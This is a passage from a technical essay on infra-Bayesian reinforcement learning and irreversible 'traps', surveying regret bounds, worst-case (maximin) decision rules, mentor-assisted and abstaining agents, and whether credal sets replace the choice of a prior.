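Appel and Kosoy reduced a factor of Z² in the thesis's bound for these problems to Z, where Z is the dimension of the class of models. With Z = 50, the new bound is about fifty times lower. Their framework also covers much more than levers, since an action can be a complete policy for one episode of a longer task, and its outcome can be everything that happens in that episode.

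Appel and Kosoy's method trades off earning reward against learning which models are wrong. In each round, the agent looks for a mix of actions that, for every model, either earns nearly the best worst-case value under that model or produces an outcome that would help to show the model is wrong. For ordinary models, researchers use a symmetric distance to measure how easily data can separate two hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy need a one-sided distance, because a law that allows a wide range of behaviour can always produce the same behaviour as a narrower one, while the reverse may be impossible.

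For episodic tasks with S states, A actions per state and H steps per episode, the regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which grows faster with T. If the reward per step is at most 1, regret cannot exceed HT, so the new bound is informative only when T exceeds S³A. With 20 states and 4 actions, this is 32,000 episodes. After 3.2 million episodes, the average regret per episode is at most about a tenth of the maximum.

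Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case of the thesis's problem that can be solved efficiently. In this case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the agent's action to the average outcome. For example, under one hypothesis the action might determine the combined average profit of two shops, while the adversary decides how to split it between them. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows roughly as √T. This is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and no algorithm can beat √T on them.

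They also prove that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for any of them would also give efficient algorithms for many problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. This is a serious obstacle for an agent in the real world. Kosoy and Appel started from the observation that agents have limited computing power, but so far the efficient results cover only a narrow class of laws.

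All of these results assume that no action permanently affects what the agent can achieve. In the thesis and in Kosoy and Pathak's paper, each action's credal set never changes, so the agent can return to the best lever after any mistake. In the episodic task, a bad move can ruin the rest of an episode, but the next episode starts afresh. Appel and Kosoy suggest self-driving cars as an application, but their episodic bound would apply only if a car that crashed in one episode were undamaged at the start of the next.

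An agent can also satisfy the bounds after doing itself lasting harm. Appel and Kosoy allow the adversary to react to the agent's entire history. Suppose that under the true law, lever A's average reward can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and lever B's reward is always 0.2. In the real environment, lever A gives 0.9 until the agent pulls lever B, and 0.3 from then on. An agent that tries B once loses 0.6 per round for the rest of its life, but its regret is still close to 0 because the law guarantees only 0.3 per round.

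The learning algorithms do not avoid unfamiliar actions either. Kosoy and Pathak first explain a simpler algorithm with regret of about T^(2/3). It plays one action for a block of rounds, 10,000 if there are a million rounds in total, and takes the average outcome. If the average falls outside its estimate of the outcomes the law allows, it enlarges the estimate. If the estimate contains no possible outcome yet for some action, the algorithm tries that action next. Otherwise it picks the action with the highest worst-case value under the current estimate. That value is likely to be too high, because the estimate leaves out outcomes the algorithm has not seen. The agent is therefore optimistic about which law is true, even though it assumes the worst about the adversary's choice within a law.

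This kind of optimism is safe in a bandit problem. If the adversary has been withholding a bad outcome, the agent suffers it for one block and then corrects its estimate. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the number of corrections grows only logarithmically with block length. An agent that fell into a trap could not use the correction.

### Why the theory sets traps aside

In an online exchange with Kosoy, Cohen at first thought that they had been working along very similar lines. After reading part of the 2020 paper, Kosoy replied that the two approaches were very different. Cohen used pessimism to avoid traps and assumed realizability, whereas infra-Bayesianism dealt with non-realizability and was, to a first approximation, "orthogonal to dealing with traps". Cohen accepted that the theorems were very different, but said that the rule for choosing actions resembled infra-Bayesianism whatever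 anyone proved about it. Kosoy agreed that both used maximin and that there might be a way to merge them.

If one law contained exactly the world-models in Cohen and Hutter's set, an infra-Bayesian agent with only that law would choose the same policy as their agent does when it acts for itself. The agents differ in how they treat separate hypotheses. Suppose a model that predicts disaster after some new action has a weight of 1 in 100,000. In Cohen and Hutter's agent with β = 0.9999995, the model is in the set and can rule out the action by itself. If an infra-Bayesian agent has the same model as a separate law, the model lowers the action's average value by at most 0.00001. The infra-Bayesian agent also has no mentor to ask.

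Kosoy's side of the exchange fits the theorems about learning. In the most general one that *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports, Kosoy proves that any class of communicating laws with finitely many states is learnable. A law is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the law. This condition rules out traps by definition. The room with one door fails it because the agent cannot get back in.

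The theorem needs some condition of this kind. An ordinary environment is a law that leaves nothing open, so the two-door pair is also a pair of laws, and no policy can have low regret under both. The guarantee that an agent earns at least what any true law allows then no longer applies, since it holds only for learnable classes. (Putting both environments of the one-door room into a single law would make the class learnable, but only because that law guarantees no more than the 0.5 the agent gets by staying.)

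Suppose the guessing game is changed so that the first wrong guess locks the agent out with a reward of 0 forever. Testing the law is still worth 0.8 under the even-bit law, but under the empty law the worst case for testing falls from almost 0.6 to almost 0. Testing is now better than always passing only if the even-bit law has a weight above about 0.75, where previously 0.003 was enough. Giving the agent a longer life also stops lowering this threshold. The agent still uses the infra-Bayesian rule throughout, but it depends on its prior as much as the Bayesian in front of the door does.

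Kosoy still treats traps and non-realizability as separate subproblems. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives each its own research directions and presents infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as an approach to non-realizability. According to the paper, traps make computation difficult as well as preventing learnability. Once traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. The priors for which efficient algorithms exist avoid this difficulty by excluding irreversible transitions.

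According to the agenda, traps are also especially troublesome in environments with other agents, because other agents have memories. Insulting someone who can remember it forever is irreversible. This is awkward for infra-Bayesianism, because the presence of other agents is one of its main reasons for giving up realizability. An agent might have a good law for how its neighbours behave and still permanently lose their cooperation while learning it.

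Two of the agenda's proposals for handling traps are attempts to let an agent learn safely. In the first, the agent can run programs internally as well as act in the world. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can experiment with them freely and use what it learns to plan better under a prior that includes traps. Kosoy has since sketched a version in which the agent simulates its own prior to learn simple rules about which actions are safe, before it has to rely on them. This would help with the computational problem, but simulating a prior cannot correct a wrong probability of ruin in that prior.

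The second proposal, which Kosoy calls the expanding safety envelope, gives the agent some actions it knows from the start are safe. Exploring them may show that other actions are safe, and exploring those may reveal more. Researchers could compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions it can discover to be safe in this way. Kosoy warns that under a rich prior the agent could only establish safety approximately. The method also needs safe actions that provide information about dangerous ones. In the room with one door, staying is safe but reveals nothing about what lies beyond, so the agent never learns whether the door is safe.

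## Whether worst-case reasoning avoids traps without outside help

The maximin agent in the room with one door stays safe because staying guarantees 0.5. The agent compares only the worst-case values of its options, regardless of whether they are irreversible. It therefore avoids a trap when some other option has a better worst case. Small changes to the example remove that option, and one of them makes the agent choose the trap.

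### Rooms without a safe option

Neither door is safe in both environments. A policy that takes the left door with probability q has an expected value of q if the left door is good and 1 − q if the right one is. The lower of these values is highest at q = 0.5, so the maximin agent tosses a coin and takes the wrong door half the time. Tossing a coin helps only if the imaginary adversary has to choose the environment before the toss. If the adversary can choose after seeing the result, both doors have a worst-case value of 0, and maximin ranks them equally.

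In the example of the room with one door, the maximin rule no longer protects the agent if the agent also considers a third environment, in which every action gives a reward of 0 forever. Every policy, including staying and entering, then has a worst-case value of 0, so the rule has no basis for preferring one to another. Since the maximin rule ignores probabilities, a single environment like this causes the tie, however unlikely it is. A designer who adds pessimistic models to make the agent more careful can therefore remove its reason to be careful.

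One way to break the tie is to compare second-lowest values, which would favour staying by 0.5 to 0. This doesn't work for a convex set, which contains infinitely many mixtures of its members and so has no second-worst one. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead treat the hopeless environment as a separate law, which then has no effect on the choice. Cohen and Hutter's agent calls its mentor when no option has a worst-case value above 0.

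In a variant of this example, the third environment is slightly better. The room gives a reward of 0 from the first step, and the door leads to a reward of 0.01 per step. In the bad environment, the door now also leads to 0.01 per step.

| Policy | Good environment | Bad environment | Failing room | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stay until the reward drops, then enter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01γ | 0.01γ |
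| Never enter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin agent goes through the door at once. With γ = 0.99, the patient policy does worse by 0.0001 in the failing room and better by 0.49 in the bad environment, but maximin compares only each policy's worst case. A door that leads to 0.01 per step forever is still a trap, and the agent goes through it without any evidence that the room is failing.

Minimax regret, another worst-case rule, can lead the agent into the trap even in the original example. It picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the agent enters with probability q. Its regret is 0.5(1 − q) if the environment is good, because it may miss the better room, and 0.5q if the environment is bad. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0.5, where both are 0.25. The agent therefore walks into the trap with probability 0.5 if the environment is bad.

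If the reward for staying is s instead of 0.5, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 − s for entering. The agent enters 10% of the time when the reward for staying is 0.9, and 90% of the time when it is 0.1. Minimax regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so the agent has to guard against wrongly staying as well as wrongly entering. Low regret is also a goal in learning theory, but guaranteeing it does not by itself guarantee caution.

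### The hot stove

Kosoy never meant infra-Bayesianism to deal with traps, and an infra-Bayesian agent can lose its reason to avoid even a harm it understands. Matolcsi illustrates this with a story in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It knows no other laws, so it expects the worst from everything else. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, as it would expect. When the rain stops, the agent decides that Murphy is trying to lure it to the stove, and keeps away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, so they can't be bait. The agent touches the stove to celebrate, because it has no plan for such luck.

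A numerical example shows why a regret bound allows this. Suppose Murphy gives the agent a reward between 0.1 and 1 at each step, and touching the stove reduces that reward by 0.1. An agent that never touches the stove is guaranteed at least 0.1 per step, and no policy can guarantee more. A second agent touches the stove whenever its average reward so far, before subtracting burns, is above 0.3. Murphy can keep it at the stove only by keeping that average above 0.3, which leaves the agent with an average of more than 0.2 after the burns. The second agent is therefore also guaranteed at least 0.1 per step, and its regret under the law is zero. If the reward before burns happens to be 0.9 at every step, this agent burns its hand at every step from the second onwards and gets 0.8 instead of 0.9.

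A burnt hand heals, so touching the stove is not a trap. But the guarantee has the same gap when the damage is lasting, as in the earlier example where pulling one lever permanently lowers another lever's reward.

The best fix Matolcsi has heard of is to give the agent laws under which the stove always burns and everything unrelated to the stove lowers the average reward by at most x, with a separate law for each of many values of x. In the example above, suppose one law guarantees an average reward of at least 0.85, apart from the stove's effect. Murphy then can't push the reward below 0.85 if the agent avoids the stove, but it can fall to 0.75 if the agent touches it. Touching the stove therefore has a regret of 0.1 under that law, so an agent that has learned the law would stay away.

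Matolcsi doubts that any law can express this, because an average must be taken over some period. A law might require at least 80 good steps in every 100. But if good and bad runs keep getting longer, the world eventually violates every law of that kind, and then nothing restrains the agent. A law could instead use an average over the agent's whole life, weighted by the discount factor γ. But laws must not depend on γ, because learnability means that an agent can master one fixed class of laws as γ approaches 1.

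Problems arise if the laws an agent considers can depend on how long it lives. Suppose that under one law, stoves burn the agent's hands for the first half of its life and then turn things to gold. However long the agent lives, it can test this law only by spending half its life with burnt hands. If the change instead came after a fixed number of burns, such as a million, the test would take up only a small fraction of a long enough life.

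One commenter defended the agent's behavior as exploration, and said early chemists playing with unknown substances may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent has finished exploring, because it has been burnt by the stove many times, yet it touches the stove again when the weather changes. The commenter agreed that a regret bound does not rule this out, but expected a natural learning algorithm to touch the stove only if it had a plausible hypothesis under which doing so made sense. The commenter also looked for a stricter requirement, such as converging to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. That attempt failed because a broad law and a more detailed one can both be true, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both.

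### Asking someone who knows

The agent cannot learn which door is good from any worst-case rule. Kosoy concludes in the 2019 paper on delegation that an agent facing traps needs prior knowledge, and points out that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so it may be easier to let the agent ask a person. Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent are both pessimistic and also ask a mentor. Mentee, the agent in Cohen and colleagues' paper on curiosity, asks a mentor but is not pessimistic.

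Mentee keeps a posterior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it estimates how much these posteriors would change if the mentor took over for a while, and it defers with a probability that rises with the estimate. Otherwise it maximises expected value like any Bayesian. Cohen and colleagues assume that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its priors have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn. The probability of deferring then goes to 0, because an agent that kept deferring at a steady rate would gain infinite information.

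In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The theorems give no convergence rate, total number of queries or bound on mistakes. Cohen and colleagues claim safety only for Mentee's exploration, and say that poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction when it acts on its own beliefs.

In one experiment, Mentee moved through a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and falling into a trap meant a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Since the mentor had no skill at finding reward, Mentee apparently needed it for its knowledge of the traps.

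Kosoy's delegating agent has explicit bounds, but they require stronger assumptions. There are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it takes the best action with probability above some ε. Each hypothesis describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent regularly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

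In the two-door example, one hypothesis is that the left door is good and the advisor goes left, and the other is that the right door is good and the advisor goes right. Neither door passes the check, because for each door there is a hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it. The agent therefore delegates once, and the advisor takes the good door. The check is a worst-case rule over the surviving hypotheses, but it gets the agent through the good door only because the advisor knows which door that is.

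Ignoring constants, the agent's regret shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, or a lifetime of about a hundred million steps, the regret is 0.01 and the agent delegates a hundred times. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the start, so regret includes the full loss from falling into a trap, and the agent can end up doing far better than its advisor. The constants are large, though. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that lose about one step's reward, the bound on regret falls below 0.1 only for lifetimes of more than about 600 billion steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1.

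### Asking in situations that never repeat

A self-driving car never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it cannot work through a finite list of states. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that advice carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the mentor would take some action in one situation, taking it in another adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. The agent has to bring its total probability of catastrophe over all T steps close to the mentor's, without ever observing how risky its actions were.

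Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides a range of situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the others.

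Suppose the agent acts a million times and asks a thousand times, and there are 10,000 sections between 0 and 1. It never asks about at least 9,000 of them, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. If risk grows by 1 per unit of distance, a wrong guess has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

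The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where no mistake is fatal. It predicts the mentor's action with a standard learning algorithm, and asks for help if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked and saw the mentor take the predicted action. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If n numbers describe a situation, then over T steps the agent's extra probability of catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 1)), and its queries grow as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)). For n = 1 and a million steps, the extra probability is 0.01 and the agent makes 100,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

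In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues extend this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same state, so if the agent enters a trap, the comparison counts the reward it loses at every later step. They show that if the agent's total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, it loses at most (T + 1)R in reward over T steps. This is because an agent that rarely departs from the mentor's policy in harmful ways visits much the same states as the mentor.

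Both the lost reward and the number of queries then grow roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10, so with n = 10 the agent could query its mentor on more than half of its steps. The guarantee also doesn't count outperforming the mentor in the agent's favor.

The algorithm has to measure distances between situations perfectly, and existing methods for recognising unfamiliar situations can be poor. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test with the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The experimenters then moved the coin and let the agent call for help. Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random.

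### Declining to act

Plaut concedes that the approach fails without a mentor. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the agent a safe option instead. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy that it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that committing gives a positive reward in one familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. Situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

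The agent draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar situation and divides it into small cells. It always abstains outside the ball, and in each cell it commits until the evidence for that cell shows that committing does harm there. Liaw and Plaut prove that its average regret per step goes to 0 without any queries. For n = 1, the main term of their bound on total regret is T^(2/3)(ln T)², ignoring constants. This is larger than T at a million steps and about 8% of T at a trillion.

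The maximin rule would not produce this behaviour. In every situation except the familiar one, committing could give a negative reward, as far as the agent knows, while abstaining always gives 0. A maximin agent would therefore abstain in all those situations forever, even if committing always gave a reward of 1. Liaw and Plaut's agent learns because it accepts limited losses inside the ball.

Their agent also needs situations that are safe enough to learn from. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation lies at a distance of T from the familiar one, no algorithm can make average regret vanish, because a single experiment could cause a loss proportional to the agent's lifetime. Their model doesn't contain traps in the strict sense, since an agent with a long enough life can make up for any fixed loss. They leave inescapable states for future work.

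### What would settle the question

The examples with one and two doors show that no guarantee of low regret can cover every class of environments with traps. In some classes, though, an agent can easily avoid the traps without a mentor. Suppose the room with two doors has a window that shows what lies behind them, and looking takes one step without reward. An agent that looks first has a regret of 1 − γ. The maximin rule selects this policy, and a Bayesian agent also chooses it if γ is higher than the probability it gives to the door more likely to be safe.

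The question remains open for the cases in between, where the agent does not know where the traps are and has only indirect evidence, such as warnings or near misses. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after a serious case of food poisoning. To settle the question for such a class, one would have to prove either that an agent without help can keep its regret low despite real traps, or that no such agent can. For infra-Bayesian agents, the first proof would mean extending Kosoy's theorem beyond communicating laws.

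A positive result would still have to show that the agent avoided traps because of the worst-case rule. Bayes-optimal agents, which average over their hypotheses, already learn any countable class of environments that can be learned at all. The worst-case rule would therefore have to protect the agent when the true environment is missing from its hypotheses, or protect it sooner than averaging does.

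## Whether choosing a credal set replaces choosing a prior

A designer who gives an agent a credal set can specify a range for the probability of the good room instead of an exact value. But the designer still has to choose the ends of that range. Critics of worst-case agents can therefore argue that using a credal set only replaces the problem of choosing a prior with the similar problem of choosing these endpoints.

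The room with one door supports the critics. Suppose the probability p of the good environment lies between a and b. Entering is worth p, so its worst case is a, and staying is worth 0.5. The maximin agent therefore enters if a is above 0.5 and stays if a is below it, like a Bayesian with p = a. The upper bound b makes no difference, so the agent stays with a range of 0.4 to 0.9 and enters with a range of 0.51 to 0.52. A designer who can't decide whether a should be 0.49 or 0.51 is no better off than a Bayesian who can't decide between those values for p.

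The choice of a can matter more when the agent has evidence. Suppose a lamp beside the door shows green or red and is right 99% of the time in either environment. An agent that enters only on green has a value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 in the good environment and 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.495 in the bad one. The average is 0.495 + 0.5p, which is more than 0.5 if p is above 0.01. A maximin agent with a = 0.02 therefore enters when the lamp is green. With a = 0 it never enters, and a better lamp wouldn't help, because even if the lamp were wrong only once in a million times, the worst-case value of relying on it would be just under the 0.5 from staying out.

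An agent with a = 0 resembles a Bayesian who gives the good environment a prior probability of 0, which no evidence can raise. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove a similar result in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems* for planners who use data to choose a treatment, where the data would not fully reveal its effect however much they had. In a large class of such problems, a planner can maximise the lowest expected welfare by ignoring the data.

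### The least favourable prior

The minimax theorem extends the one-door result to many other decisions. Kosoy quotes it in the thesis on bandits for games in which two players each have finitely many strategies and may randomise. Applied to an agent with a credal set, it says that

max over policies of (lowest value over the set) = min over the set of (best value of any policy).

The left side is what the maximin agent can guarantee. The right side is the lowest value found by taking each distribution in the set as a prior and calculating what a Bayes-optimal agent with that prior would expect to earn. The distribution that gives this lowest value is the least favourable prior.

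Call the common value v. The maximin policy achieves at least v under every distribution in the set, including the least favourable prior. No policy can achieve more than v under that prior, so the maximin policy achieves exactly v and is one of the Bayes-optimal policies for it. An observer who saw only this one decision therefore could not distinguish the agent from a Bayesian with that prior.

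The theorem assumes that the agent can randomise, that the imaginary adversary chooses a distribution before seeing the result of the randomisation, and that the credal set is convex. In the finite version, the set consists of all mixtures of finitely many distributions, though more general versions allow any closed, convex set if values change continuously. An agent that lives forever has infinitely many policies, but with discounting it can ignore everything beyond a distant horizon with little loss of value.

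Without a trustworthy random device, the result can fail. Suppose the agent facing two doors may also stay in the corridor for 0.4 per step, and its set contains every probability that the left door is the good one. If it has a coin that nobody can tamper with, it uses the coin to choose a door, which guarantees an expected 0.5. If the environment can react to the coin, either door has a worst-case value of 0, so the maximin agent stays in the corridor. No Bayesian would stay, because whatever probability it gives to the left door, the likelier door is worth at least 0.5, which is more than 0.4. Infra-Bayesian theory usually assumes that the environment might tamper with random devices, so for the agents it describes, even a single choice may not be optimal under any prior.

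A least favourable prior can also fail to determine the agent's choice. With two doors and no corridor, this prior gives each door a probability of 0.5, so every policy is Bayes-optimal, but only tossing a fair coin is maximin. An agent that knew the prior but not the credal set would have no reason to toss the coin.

### Grouping environments into laws

An infra-Bayesian agent has both a prior over laws and a credal set within each law, so the designer chooses the prior and also decides which environments to group into one law. If the good and bad environments of the room with one door form a single law, the agent stays. If each is its own law, with prior weights p and 1 − p, the agent enters exactly when p is above 0.5, as a Bayesian would.

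With three environments, the designer has more ways to group them into laws. Suppose the door leads to 1 per step in the good environment, 0.6 in a fair one and 0 in the bad one, and the designer gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A law that combines several environments gets their total weight. Staying is worth 0.5 in every case.

| Laws | Value of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good; fair; bad | 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.78 | Enter |
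| Good; fair or bad | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | Enter |
| Good or fair; bad | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54 | Enter |
| Good or bad; fair | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Stay |
| Good, fair or bad | 0 | Stay |

The environments and their weights are the same in every row. Grouping the bad environment with the good one instead of the fair one lowers the value of entering from 0.60 to 0.18, because taking the worst case now removes the contribution of the most heavily weighted environment.

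Kosoy has pointed out that a prior over laws amounts to a single, larger credal set. That set contains every distribution formed by picking one distribution from each law and averaging them with the laws' weights. In the original one-door example, suppose a law that guarantees a good room has weight 0.4, a law that guarantees a bad room has weight 0.1, and a law that allows either has weight 0.5. The probability of a good room then ranges from 0.4, if the third law always gives a bad room, to 0.9, if it always gives a good one. This is the agent with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9. Since a is the weight of the law that guarantees a good room, a designer who chooses the laws and their weights has chosen a.

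In an online discussion, a reader asked Kosoy how anyone could justify probabilities for laws when none of the hypotheses is true. Kosoy answered that the true environment need only satisfy some informative law on the list. One could start from a simplicity prior that is too complex to compute with and replace each environment in it with a manageable law that the environment satisfies, keeping the weights. But the replacement also determines which environments share a law. The agent stays if both one-door environments become the law "staying pays 0.5 and anything may happen behind the door", but it compares the laws' weights if each law keeps a description of what is behind the door.

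Kosoy also noted that an agent can hold a set of priors over laws instead of one prior. Bayesian regret is the special case where the set contains a single prior, and worst-case regret is the case where it contains all possible priors. The designer doesn't have to commit to exact weights but must choose which priors to include. In the room with one door, a set of priors that gives the good law a probability between 0.4 and 0.9 produces the same agent as before.

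### A punishing model needs no weight

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior makes an agent follow an arbitrary policy by giving enough weight to an environment that punishes departures from it. Under the maximin rule, the punishing environment only has to be in the credal set and needs no weight.

Any credal set is closed, so for any policy π it contains an environment in which π does worst, with some value v. Suppose we add a twin of this environment that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The lowest value of π is still v, because π never triggers the punishment. Any other policy earns the same as π in the twin until it departs, and nothing afterwards, so its lowest value can't exceed v. No policy therefore beats π under the maximin rule, and any policy that departs while π's expected future reward in the twin is still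 positive does strictly worse.

For example, suppose the agent knows that the left lever gives a reward of 0.1 per pull and the right lever gives 1. The designer then adds one environment in which pulling the right lever leads to 0 forever. The lowest value is now 0.1 for pulling left and 0 for pulling right, so the agent always pulls left. A Bayesian would do the same only if it gave the added environment a probability above 0.9. As with the dogmatic prior, the agent never collects the evidence that would rule out the added environment.

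How the environments are grouped into laws matters here too. If the punishing environment is a separate law with weight w, pulling right is worth 1 − w to an infra-Bayesian agent, and the threshold is again 0.9.

Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on the same kind of model, μ_E, which a high pessimism level β keeps in the set at a tiny weight. Departing from π is unprecedented until somebody does it, so if a short program can recognise departures from π, a high enough β will make the agent leave them to its mentor, and its caution and dogmatism therefore have the same cause. The agent can recover because the mentor may depart from π and receive a reward, which refutes the punishing model. A maximin agent without a mentor cannot recover this way.

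### What no single prior can reproduce

The least favourable prior can differ from one decision to another. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. In the version Kosoy works through, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People can buy bets that pay $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. They usually value red and black equally within each urn, but will pay less for either bet on the second urn.

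A Bayesian can't value both bets on the second urn below a bet on the first. If the probability of red in the second urn is r, the bet on red is worth 100r dollars and the bet on black 100(1 − r) dollars. These add up to $100, so at least one of the bets is worth $50 or more, which is at least as much as a bet on the first urn. Under the maximin rule, with a credal set in which r ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet is worth $40, because the least favourable prior has r = 0.4 for the bet on red and r = 0.6 for the bet on black.

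Suppose a designer uses one credal set for two tasks, with the probability p of environment G between 0.3 and 0.7 and environment H as the alternative. In the first task, going through a door gives a reward of 1 per step in G and 0 in H. In the second, these rewards are reversed. Staying gives 0.5 per step in both tasks. The maximin agent strictly prefers to stay in both. A Bayesian agent enters in the first task if p is above 0.5 and in the second if p is below 0.5, and it is indifferent in both if p is exactly 0.5. The set expresses an ignorance that leads to caution in both tasks, which no single value of p can do.

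An agent with one fixed reward function chooses a policy for its whole life at the start, and so makes only one decision. Where the minimax theorem applies, a single prior then accounts for everything the agent does. But the designer still needs the credal set, because finding this least favourable prior requires the set, the rewards and the list of available policies, and a change to any of these may change the prior.

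A maximin policy also earns at least v in every environment in the set, a guarantee that a Bayes-optimal policy may lack. The Bayesian who always takes the left door under a 50–50 prior also expects 0.5, but earns nothing if the right door is the good one. The maximin guarantee doesn't cover environments that the designer left out of the set.

Some learning results need no prior over hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy bound the regret for every model in a class at once, and Kosoy and Pathak do the same for their efficient algorithm. Their learner is given the possible actions, outcomes and hypotheses, the reward function and the number of rounds, but no weights that favour one hypothesis over another.

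The designer still has to choose the class of hypotheses. In Kosoy and Pathak's problem, a number S between 0 and 1 limits how close the equations in a hypothesis may come to grazing the ball of possible outcomes. Lowering S admits more hypotheses, but the regret bound grows as a power of 1/S. This dependence is milder than in the door example, where a tiny change in a reverses the agent's choice, but it is only possible without traps. For the two-door pair, no uniform bound can guarantee a better result than the coin toss.

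Kosoy says that a uniform bound usually requires limiting the complexity of the hypotheses. Otherwise, the bound has to be looser for more complex hypotheses, and a prior over laws is one way to set how much looser. An average regret of 0.001 implies a regret of at most 0.1 under a law with weight 0.01, but gives no useful bound for a law with weight 0.0001.

Kosoy's other argument for sets is that they require a designer to assume less. An agent with limited computing power can only use a simplicity prior over environments that are easy to compute. Justifying this prior requires believing that the universe as a whole is both simple and easy to compute, which Kosoy considers false. A prior over laws requires only that the universe has some properties that are simple and easy to compute. On this view, choosing laws is easier because some of them can be true even though every precise environment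 the agent has the computing power to consider is wrong. The argument gives little guidance on choosing the weights, which determine the outcome in the room with one door.

### What determines the set

In an online exchange with Kosoy and Appel, Rohin Shah, who wrote about infra-Bayesianism for the Alignment Newsletter, imagined an agent watching a sequence of bits. The even bits come from a fair coin, and the odd bits come from another agent, which the first can't model but suspects of slightly favouring 1. A risk-averse person might bet a little on 1. Someone whose beliefs were supposed to reflect reality might admit complete ignorance about the odd bits and never bet. Shah asked whether some aspect of reality shouldn't determine which credal set is correct. It seemed to Shah that people were instead looking for a set to rationalise whatever behaviour they already wanted.

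Kosoy's first reply was that a credal set can't produce the small bet. If utility is linear in money, the best stake is everything or nothing. For example, if the probability of a 1 lies between 0.49 and 0.6, an even-odds bet on 1 has an expected loss of 2% of the stake in the worst case, so the agent bets nothing. If the range starts at 0.51, the agent bets everything. More general infra-Bayesian beliefs, which use the pairs of measures and recorded values described earlier, can make a stake in between optimal.

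Kosoy then interpreted a credal set as a factual claim that the true distribution lies inside it. If the claim is true, the agent is guaranteed a certain expected utility, and if it is false, there is no guarantee. The more general beliefs act like fuzzy claims, for which the guaranteed amount varies with the true distribution. This interpretation defines when a set is correct but doesn't determine which set to choose, because any set that contains a correct one is also correct.

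Appel replied that the agent would learn. It would hold several hypotheses, some of which leave the odd bits open while others constrain them more. It would probably bet on the odd bits now and then, and stop if it kept losing. This policy does well if the odd bits are predictable and loses little if they aren't. Shah thought this made sense, and admitted to not having fully absorbed the role of learning. But Appel's reply assumes that the agent can stop after a few losses. An agent can't test a locking door now and then, so Shah's question is still open for irreversible decisions, which matter most here.

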